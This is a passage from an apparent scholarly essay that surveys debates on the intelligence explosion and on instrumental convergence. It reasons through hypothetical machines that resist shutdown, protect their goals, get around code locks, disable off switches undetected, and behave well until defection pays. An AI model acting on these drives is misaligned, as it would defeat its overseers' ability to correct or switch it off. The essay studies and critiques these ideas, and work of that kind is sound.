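The value of q depends on how quickly the difficulty of each redesign grows compared with the machine's speed. If every redesign makes the machine twice as fast and the next one is no harder, q is 1/2. If the next one takes 1.8 times as much work, q is 1.8/2 = 0.9, and progress still accelerates. If difficulty doubles while speed rises by only half, q is 2/1.5 = 1.33 and progress slows down. The second redesign then takes 32 months, the third takes nearly 43, and the tenth takes almost 27 years.

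Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop a machine before it had redesigned itself infinitely many times. He thinks human thought is probably nowhere near those limits, so a machine could go far beyond us before reaching them. The formula also leaves out how much each redesign improves the machine, which could go through a thousand redesigns in an afternoon and gain almost nothing.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. He explains it by analogy with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, a controlled one that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. For AI, k would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible.

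If k is 0.5, a first gain of 10% leads to another of 5%, then 2.5%, which is Chalmers's case of diminishing returns. Without compounding, the gains add up to 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20%. This is the same formula as before, but here a finite total means the explosion fails. A rapid intelligence explosion requires later rounds to be quick and their gains to stay large.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step of progress, so a machine that reinvests its work soon gains almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy and people have some time to react. If k is far above 1, a machine quickly makes itself much more intelligent by rewriting its software or getting more computers.

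The pile in Chicago also shows that k alone doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. If all of them had come out at once, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. For AI, the corresponding delay might be the years it takes to build a chip factory, but a machine that can improve its own software doesn't have to wait for the factory.

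Fermi knew enough physics to calculate when his pile would become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky admits that nobody knows as much about how hard it is to improve a mind, and he presents the value of k as an open problem. He argues for a high value partly from human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time to produce each further gain in intelligence. People have also never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but a machine could do the equivalent. This is suggestive, but evolution was not directed at improving intelligence, so its timetable may be a poor guide to an engineer's.

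### Thorstad's objections, and how far the replies go

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may come to approach human intelligence but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. He complains that these extraordinary growth claims lack extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model which projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population had been growing as that model described, but the growth did not last.

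Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteen-fold, and companies made up for it by putting in far more money and labour. He says replacing human researchers with machines would not fix this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

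That last point is right, but progress doesn't necessarily slow as a result. A shortage of fish slows the catch only if the fishing fleet doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it. In the earlier example, each redesign took 1.8 times as much work as the last, but progress still accelerated because speed doubled each time. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity.

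Economists state the condition in terms of β, which measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to more research effort. If machines do all the research and their effort grows in proportion to their efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. This factor is q again, and it is below 1 whenever the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. With β = 1, q is about 0.87 if λ is 1.2 and about 1.15 if λ is 0.8, so a modest change in λ can turn acceleration into slowdown.

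*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the returns to software research may be high enough for explosive growth, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A rough calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

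Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer with the formula. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the remaining tenth, the whole can go at most ten times faster, however clever they become. Running experiments on scarce computers might be work they can't speed up. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that this objection assumes thinking and computing power are "gross complements", roughly as drivers and taxis are. Hiring more drivers does little good once every taxi is out. If extra thought can replace many of the experiments, the objection is much weaker. Even a tenfold speedup would be large, fitting ten years of research into one.

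Thorstad adds that energy, money and the size of atoms will limit hardware, and that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But the chess example depends on how performance is measured. On the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear gains in rating mean exponential gains in the odds. Chalmers had already warned that an argument that works on one measure of intelligence can fail on another, and neither side has a measure that the other must accept.

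Thorstad is most convincing about the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. He also objects that Chalmers substitutes design ability for intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

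Chalmers can fall back on a weaker thesis, that proportionality holds for some type of machine for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for most versions of the explosion. But twenty years falls within Chalmers's "soon after". Thorstad has a strong case against a leap to superintelligence over a weekend, but a weaker one against a change that takes two decades and still leaves people far behind.

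### Does the machine have to want to improve?

The formula leaves out motivation. It assumes that someone or something starts the next redesign as soon as the last one ends. Ed Boyden doubted this in his MIT Technology Review article. He suggested that a very advanced intelligence might work out that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead. He found this as plausible as the murderous machines of *The Terminator*, and cited Marvin, the superintelligent robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who mostly sits around and complains.

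Boyden thought intelligence might even make the problem worse, because a cleverer mind sees more possibilities, and some will distract it from what it set out to do. Things that imitate a motive's goal can also hijack it, as drugs do in people. He therefore wanted engineers to build in "motivation amplification", so that each machine would pass on the drive to continue as well as the ability. Otherwise the process might settle at a fixed point, a value that a repeated operation no longer changes. For example, if you repeatedly halve a number and add 1, 10 becomes 6, then 4, then 3, and the results close in on 2. Boyden's example of a fixed point in society is a world of people who watch videos forever.

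A company would not keep a machine like Marvin, though. Engineers whose new model complained all day would change it or go back to the old one, and they would keep the models that did the work. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, allows for this when he writes that a human-level AI "will be motivated, or used" to create its successors. Machines can keep improving if people simply use them this way. Vinge allows for it too, in a short statement of his view reproduced by Elon University, in which people make the smarter machines "or cause [them] to be made" by others. Competition gives companies and governments a reason to keep ordering machines to build their successors, and a machine needs only goal-directed behaviour to do so.

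This answers Boyden as long as people remain in charge and want the process to continue. It doesn't cover Good's selfish machine, which might resist the order because it sees that a successor would replace it. Chalmers thinks a single machine that greatly values creating better ones could be enough to overcome such reluctance, but only if it comes first, because existing machines might hold it back. Yudkowsky sets reluctance aside to ask how fast a machine could improve if it tried. He doesn't expect reluctance to be common, because becoming smarter would help with almost any goal. He adds that a machine would work around obstacles, unlike Fermi's uranium, which did nothing to push the control rod back out.

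If people have to prompt each redesign, they can also refuse to, but waiting for their approval could slow the process greatly. With T = 24 and q = 0.5, the tenth redesign takes about a day and a half. If a committee needs a month to approve each one, the process can never go faster than one redesign a month. A rival that tells its machine once to keep improving, and then lets it choose each new project, will soon be ahead. The competition Vinge described would therefore push companies to give their machines more and more of the initiative, even if no machine ever wanted it.

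## Why almost any goal might lead a machine to seek survival and power, 2007 to 2024

A machine that chooses its own projects needs some basis for choosing them, and the obvious one is whatever goal people have given it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that this could cause serious trouble even if the goal was to play chess. He imagined a robot that judges every option by how many chess games it will win. It would try to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody had given it an instinct for survival, because it can't play chess once it is unplugged.

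Earlier writers had not explained why a machine would want freedom or survival. Wiener's clever Greek slaves and Vinge's prisoner already wanted to be free. Omohundro's robot would try to survive even without such a wish, because surviving helps it achieve nearly any other goal.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

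Omohundro begins with self-improvement. A better algorithm helps the chess robot in every future game, so few other actions do as much for its goal. Self-improvement is also risky, because a small mistake could alter the goal itself and leave the robot playing badly, by its present standards, from then on. The robot therefore has reason to study its own workings before it changes them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said he doesn't expect engineers to be able to prevent self-improvement. If they lock the system out of its own code, it will treat the lock as another problem to solve. If they make it find self-modification repulsive, it can build a second agent to do the improved thinking.

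Omohundro next discusses rationality. Realistic systems have competing goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, and need a way to weigh them. He expects a self-improving system to write its goals as an explicit utility function, so that later versions of itself serve the same ends. He also expects it to remove any irrationality that wastes its resources.

The system then has reason to protect its utility function. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist tries to turn into a book burner. The change would be a disaster by the agent's present standards, so it should resist. Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of the chess robot, which would resist an owner who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A machine might delete part of a utility function that takes up too much storage,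 or visibly give itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

The chess robot must also protect its measure of success. A counter inside the robot records the games it has won. If its goal is to make the count as high as possible, it can add to the counter directly and give up chess, like the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. Omohundro's solution is to define the goal by what happens in the world. This is hard because the robot only learns about the world through its counters and cameras.

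The remaining drives are to protect itself, which includes resisting being unplugged, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and a system whose only goal is chess has no reason to avoid taking them from others.

These arguments show that a system would have a *reason* to do something, but Omohundro moves quickly from there to claiming that it *will* do it. Chess programs, which represent only the board, have pursued wins for decades without resisting anyone. His argument applies only to a machine that can represent plugs, owners and other computers, and can act on them.

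This doesn't require the robot to feel desire, though. It has to predict whether it will win more games plugged in or unplugged, and choose the option with more wins. That would make it hard to unplug. Samuel would have called the resulting behaviour a subsidiary intention, and he could have accepted every step of this argument without granting the machine a will.

### Does a capable machine have to maximise anything?

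Omohundro's case for rationality relies on the expected utility theorem from economics. As he states it, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities, or others can exploit it. An exploited agent loses resources without gaining anything it values.

Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she starts in New York and will pay $10 for each move to a city she likes better. In this cycle, called a money pump, she pays to go to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York, where she is $30 poorer and no better off. Competitors find some weaknesses of this kind in people and firms, but Omohundro thinks a machine that could inspect itself would look for all of its own in advance and remove them if that didn't take too many resources.

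The pressure to be coherent may be weaker than he suggests. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by having incoherent beliefs if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet, and it saves the effort of making them consistent.

The theorem also proves less than it seems to. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that some utility function fits any behaviour at all, just as one fits Dennett's lectern, provided the function can apply to whole histories of the world. The woman driving in circles, for example, isn't wasting her money if she enjoys the drive. Similarly, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to the history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. Nobody can pump money out of this robot, yet it does nothing to prevent anyone from switching it off.

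The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without having a utility function. The usual theorems assume that the agent can rank any two options, and people often can't. Someone might have no preference between a career in law and a career in art, and still have none if law came with a $100 bonus. She could then lose the bonus by swapping law with the bonus for art, and art for law without it. She can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. Yet no single number could represent how much she values art. If art were worth the same to her as law with the bonus, it would be worth more than law without it, and she doesn't prefer art to law.

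A machine might likewise lack a preference between running for a long time and stopping early, and so have no reason to give anything up to keep running. Money pumps therefore don't show that every capable machine will try to survive, or that engineers will build machines that lack this preference. People want machines that repair websites and bring them things, and will pay for ones that get around obstacles. If survival turns out to be a common instrumental goal, it will be because of what buyers demand and what training produces, and will have little to do with the theorem.

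### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's 2012 paper makes a similar case but relies less on perfect rationality. It rests on instrumental convergence and on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This makes the orthogonality thesis easy to accept, since such skill can serve any end. Some philosophers would object that a fully rational being would see that counting grains of sand is a waste of a life. Bostrom answers with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a machine could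 plan superbly and fail to appreciate a moral truth, or fail to be moved by it.

Bostrom acknowledges limits to the thesis. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones people will build. Engineers might give a machine the goal they intended, or copy a human brain along with its motives. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human values. That was a natural guess when programmers wrote goals by hand, but it looks less certain now that language models learn so much about human values from text, whether or not they act on it.

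Bostrom's list of convergent goals is close to Omohundro's: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. He considers keeping one's goals more fundamental than survival, at least for software. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another carries on with the same goal.

Each item has exceptions. An agent may change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. It may not need much intelligence of its own if it can get reliable advice. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life, and digests part of its brain. Resources are worth acquiring only if they provide more than the agent uses up to get them, and an agent with strong rivals, or without the technology to use them, may not try.

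But he warns that even a machine with a modest goal may seek more and more resources. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check makes it slightly more certain, so if it has nothing better to do, it has a reason to keep checking and to acquire more equipment for the purpose.

Bostrom's most worrying conclusion is that a machine's good behaviour can be poor evidence of what it will do later. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because cooperation helps it calculate more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying them, its behaviour would change at once, and people watching it would have seen only good conduct until then.

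### Fetching the coffee

The AI researcher Stuart Russell put the argument for survival in one sentence, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores 1 point for fetching the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can stop it, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables its off switch first, losing 0.02 points for the time and effort, its expected score rises to 0.98.

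- Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

The robot disables the switch, though it doesn't value its own existence and would accept being scrapped once the coffee was on the table. If disabling the switch carried a penalty of 0.15, the second figure would drop to 0.85 and the robot would leave the switch alone. With these scores, disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever the chance of an interruption is greater than the penalty.

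A robot told to fetch coffee would disable its off switch only if it knew about the switch, had some way to disable it, and was scored on nothing but fetching the coffee. Even then, disabling a switch is a long way from taking over the world. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

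*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains why penalising such behaviour in training could backfire. If disabling the switch helps the robot earn its reward, and trainers penalise this only when they notice, training may reward the robot for disabling the switch undetected.

### The off-switch game

Another remedy is to change the robot's goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, studied a game in which a person can press a robot's off switch but the robot can disable the switch first. A robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the person is perfectly rational. The researchers then made the robot uncertain about how good its action was and had it treat the person's choice as evidence about that.

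Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is, but the robot doesn't.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the person lets the good action go ahead and stops the bad one. The robot now has a reason to keep its off switch working and no reason to switch itself off.

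The same change affects the calculation in the coffee example, which at first treated a lost coffee as the only effect of an interruption. Suppose instead that the person reaches for the switch only when a toddler is in the robot's path, and that carrying on would be worth −5. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) − 0.02 = 0.38, less than the 0.90 that leaving it alone is still worth.

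But people make mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting alone only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot becomes 95% sure that its action is good, it does better to overrule anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this trade-off. A robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let that person switch it off, but one too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

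The robot defers less as it learns, and if its confidence is justified, overruling the person does them good, though they may not find that reassuring. The robot in this game also has the right final goal from the start, which is to do whatever is best for the human, and it is unsure only what that is. People were mostly worried about how to give a machine that goal. A robot whose goal is to make paperclips may be unsure how many exist, but it gains nothing by asking its owner whether making them is a good idea.

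### Counting the ways to stay switched on

The coffee robot has one particular goal, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what happens across all possible goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published in its final form in 2021. For example, suppose a machine can end up in one of four states, which are shutdown and three others it can reach only by staying on. If the rewards for all four are drawn at random in the same way, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best in 3 cases out of 4. With 99 other states, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100. The rewards don't favour survival itself, and staying on is best more often only because it can lead to more states.

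The theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. A machine that gets a reward of 10 for shutdown and 4, 2 and 0 for the three other states would shut itself down. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four states, and shutdown gets the 10 in only 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a wide class of environments and for any assignment of rewards, at least half of such rearrangements favour the action that keeps more possibilities open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises "half" to "three-quarters" for avoiding shutdown in their toy environment. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

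They define the power of a state as how well the machine could do from there, on average over the possible rewards:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the greatest total reward the machine could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, being shut down forever has a power of 0.5. A state that leads to a choice of three permanent outcomes has a power of 0.75, because the best of three draws is usually better than a single draw.

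These results concern optimal policies, the best possible behaviour for a given reward. A trained system does what training has led it to do, which may be far from optimal. The program that learned to go to green doors isn't maximising its reward for leaving mazes, and a system that has never represented its off switch won't try to stop anyone from using it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore covers learned policies in a separate chapter.

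Rearranging the rewards is also a poor model of how systems get their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing, not from shuffling, and trainers don't shuffle rewards either.

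The figure of 3 in 4 therefore means little for a trained system, though the true figure isn't necessarily lower. Trainers mostly reward systems for finishing tasks, which a system can't do once it has been switched off. Rewarding systems this way could make resistance to shutdown more common than the counting argument implies, or less common if trainers also reward them for stopping when asked.

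Thorstad has another argument against the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there, so one could make machines safe by telling them about it. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states never mattered much, and shutdown isn't unattractive merely because it counts as one state.

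### Loosemore's nanny

Arguments from counting and arithmetic depend on the assumption that the machine follows its goal whatever the consequences. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacked that assumption. The nanny is an AI whose programmers told it to maximise human pleasure, so it plans to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore found this incoherent because the machine is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it thinks that being kind to people means violently forcing them onto drips.

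Loosemore traced the mistake to what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The nanny never suspects its reasoning, even when its own builders tell it that its conclusion must be wrong. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities are unreliable and its searches stop before they are complete, so it could hardly act as if it were infallible. He expected even a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account. Since he thought Omohundro's single-minded machines depend on the same doctrine, he dismissed the drives as well.

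Yudkowsky had already answered this argument, in a passage that Loosemore quotes. People who argue this way, he wrote, picture the AI as a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads its own code and decides whether to obey it. No such reader exists apart from the code. The nanny may know that its programmers meant something else, but this changes what it does only if its goal refers to what they meant. If it doubted its own reasoning, it would check whether drips really do maximise pleasure, and it might find that they do.

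Loosemore says these scenarios make sense only if the nanny answers its programmers with "I don't care". But that answer is not contradictory. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception without feeling they have made a logical error.

Loosemore does better on a narrower point. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks with the programmers, and objected that a machine told to maximise their satisfaction might do it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check *before* it acts would rewire anyone before asking. This is a fair question, because rewiring brains is a way to "maximise satisfaction", whereas "ask first" only limits what the machine may do. The idea of checking doesn't itself lead to the disaster, though someone would still have to get the limit to hold in a very capable machine.

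The robot in the off-switch game also has the self-doubt that Loosemore wanted, and there it does make the robot safer. But it helps only because the robot's goal is to do what the person wants, and its doubt is about whether its action does that.

Loosemore also observed that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the rigid, logical kind, while some seven billion human minds of a more flexible kind already existed. Language models have since given him some support, because they have turned out to be closer to the flexible kind, with no hand-written list of goals and a strong sensitivity to context. But flexible minds can still seek power, as some people have against the wishes of everyone around them.

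### Useful, worth pursuing, worth a catastrophe

Other critics accept that a machine might pursue a strange goal but ask how much follows from that. Bostrom says that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on the drawbacks and the alternatives as well as the benefits.

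He then tests the thesis on Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires as numbers, one for each way the world could turn out, and supposes that the numbers are drawn at random without favouring any outcome. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts with different consequences, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds whether she is choosing between tea and coffee or between leaving humanity alone and using our atoms for something else.

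With more options, or more steps, he does find biases:

- **Sia prefers acts that leave less to chance.** An act with a certain result may be worth a great deal or very little to her. A gamble on four equally likely results is worth their average, and averages are less extreme, so the gamble is less often her best option (and less often her worst).
- **Sia tends to keep her desires.** Suppose she can choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires, or change them and end up with *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, and changing them gives her one. If the three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.
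- **Sia prefers choices that lead to more choices.** The reason is the same, and it agrees with what Turner and colleagues found.

This confirms one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals, and critics dispute even that. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because the goal is no longer its own. That seems right about the agent after the change, but before the change it still has the goal and can foresee that abandoning it will make the goal harder to achieve.

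A bias towards having more choices can also favour risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so the bias favours it. He adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

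To assume nothing about Sia's desires, Gallow treats her liking for each possible world as independent of her liking for all the others. If she loves a world with 1,000 paperclips, we can't infer how she feels about one with 1,001. Almost all the desires he draws at random therefore have no pattern, and no trainer would aim at them. A desire for more of something, or for a task to succeed, does have a pattern, and resources and survival help satisfy it in many situations. This is a good reason to expect more convergence than he finds. But it relies on knowing something about the goal, and Gallow's main contention is that nobody can infer catastrophe from intelligence without such knowledge.

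Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He concludes that the claim about power contains at least some truth but may not predict much, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. Whether a factory or a university gives more power, for example, depends on what the agent wants to do. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since control over everything includes both.

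Thorstad thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim than either of these, namely that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone would try to rule the world. People hold back partly because they would fail, but also because they care about other things, which limits what they will do for money.

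Suppose the coffee robot also loses 0.1 for defying its owner. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88, which is less than the 0.90 for leaving it alone, so a very small penalty has made the robot safe. But if the task were worth 100, perhaps because the robot was fetching medicine, leaving the switch alone would be worth 90 and disabling it would be worth 100 − 0.02 − 0.1 = 99.88. The same penalty would no longer make any difference. Thorstad calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping", and says that those who expect catastrophe have to show that developers will really deploy machines whose goals swamp everything else. Some wrong goals are harmless, such as slightly overvaluing green tea.

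Thorstad doubts that they can show this, partly because of language models. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

This is good evidence that such a system would understand what people meant by the instruction, but much weaker evidence about what it would do. Bostrom never supposed that his machines would be unable to understand people, and a model trained on human writing would probably give the same answer whether or not the reasons would guide its actions. A more informative test, which researchers have since run, is to give an agent a task and a working off switch and see which one it protects.

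## The reply that machines want nothing, 2014 to 2022

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought his arguments to a much larger audience. Many of its critics objected to what they saw as its assumption that a machine could want anything at all, and they said little about off switches or paperclips.

Critics who said that machines want nothing had different reasons. The philosopher John Searle thought that wanting requires consciousness, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought that it requires needs. The psychologist Steven Pinker traced the desire for power to evolution, as did the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Robin Hill, who had complained about loose talk of AI "going rogue", asked where in a computer a desire could be. Any of these critics could be right about what machines lack and still be wrong to think that people are safe from machines.

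### Searle: no consciousness, no motive

Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". He was already famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a huge set of written instructions to answer Chinese messages. His answers are so good that people outside think he speaks the language, but he doesn't understand any of the symbols he handles. Searle held that computers also handle symbols without understanding them.

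The review's argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a person adds 2 and 2, she really is adding. A pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes, which count as addition because conscious people interpret them that way.
2. So a computer has no psychology of its own. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know that it was playing chess.
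3. A motive is a psychological state, and only a conscious being can really have one.
4. A malicious superintelligence is a danger only if its malice is real.
5. So there is no real danger that computers will set out by themselves to destroy us.

Searle's conclusion is about computers running programs, and it leaves open whether other kinds of machine could be conscious. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a blog post that quotes the review at length, includes his comparison with an artificial heart. An artificial heart contains no muscle tissue but pumps blood, while a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. An artificial brain would likewise have to produce consciousness and not just simulate it, and Searle said that nobody yet knows how much of the brain's chemistry this would take.

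The fourth step is the weak one. Searle anticipated the question of why appropriate behaviour isn't enough. He agreed that it is enough for flying a plane, driving a car or winning at chess, but he thought malice was different because it has to be real. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle was wrong because the danger of AI lies in what it does, and a computer that ran the whole world economy could do great harm whether or not it was conscious. Hibbard also listed failures that need no malice, such as a machine deceiving itself about what it observes or altering the people whose approval it is supposed to earn.

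The comparison with a simulated heart, which pumps no blood, doesn't help Searle here either. A plan that a computer has "merely simulated" can still have real effects, just as a simulated chess move can put a real king in check. A computer that works out how to empty a bank account and sends the right instructions will empty it.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher whose book Searle had attacked in the same review, wrote back to The New York Review of Books. He agreed with Searle that digital systems can neither think nor know, and called them "no cleverer than a toaster". But he also said that they outperform people at more and more tasks, and that the pressing problem is what their surroundings allow them to achieve.

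The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied to Searle in January 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight, controlled by Deep Blue, that can crush anyone in its way. This person would care a great deal about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about, and very little about whether it is literally a "player". People likewise predict what a bear will do without first settling whether bears are conscious. Bears' being conscious would change how people ought to treat them, but it wouldn't obviously change the advice to hikers.

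MIRI's real-world example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of faulty code in its trading algorithms. The loss shows that software can do enormous damage without a motive, but it doesn't support premise 5, that people could not correct the systems, because nobody suggests that the algorithms tried to stop the firm from switching them off.

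Bostrom had addressed the question in two passages of the book that Searle's review doesn't mention. In one, which MIRI points to, he calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In the other, a footnote, he says that a machine could have "true intentionality", contrary to Searle's view, but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns.

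Searle's argument offers little comfort, whether or not a machine must be conscious to plan as well as a person. If a machine can plan that well without consciousness, the argument doesn't make it safe. MIRI admits that nobody can rule out that consciousness is necessary, but then any machine that plans that well will be conscious, and by Searle's own account it could have real motives.

Searle's reasons for denying that computers could ever have motives are also weaker than they seem. In *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called rgb noted that Searle relies on comparing human thought with a spell-checking program on a laptop. The difference between them shows only that spell checkers have no minds, and leaves open whether a very different program could have one.

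### Brooks: a tool, and a long way from being anything else

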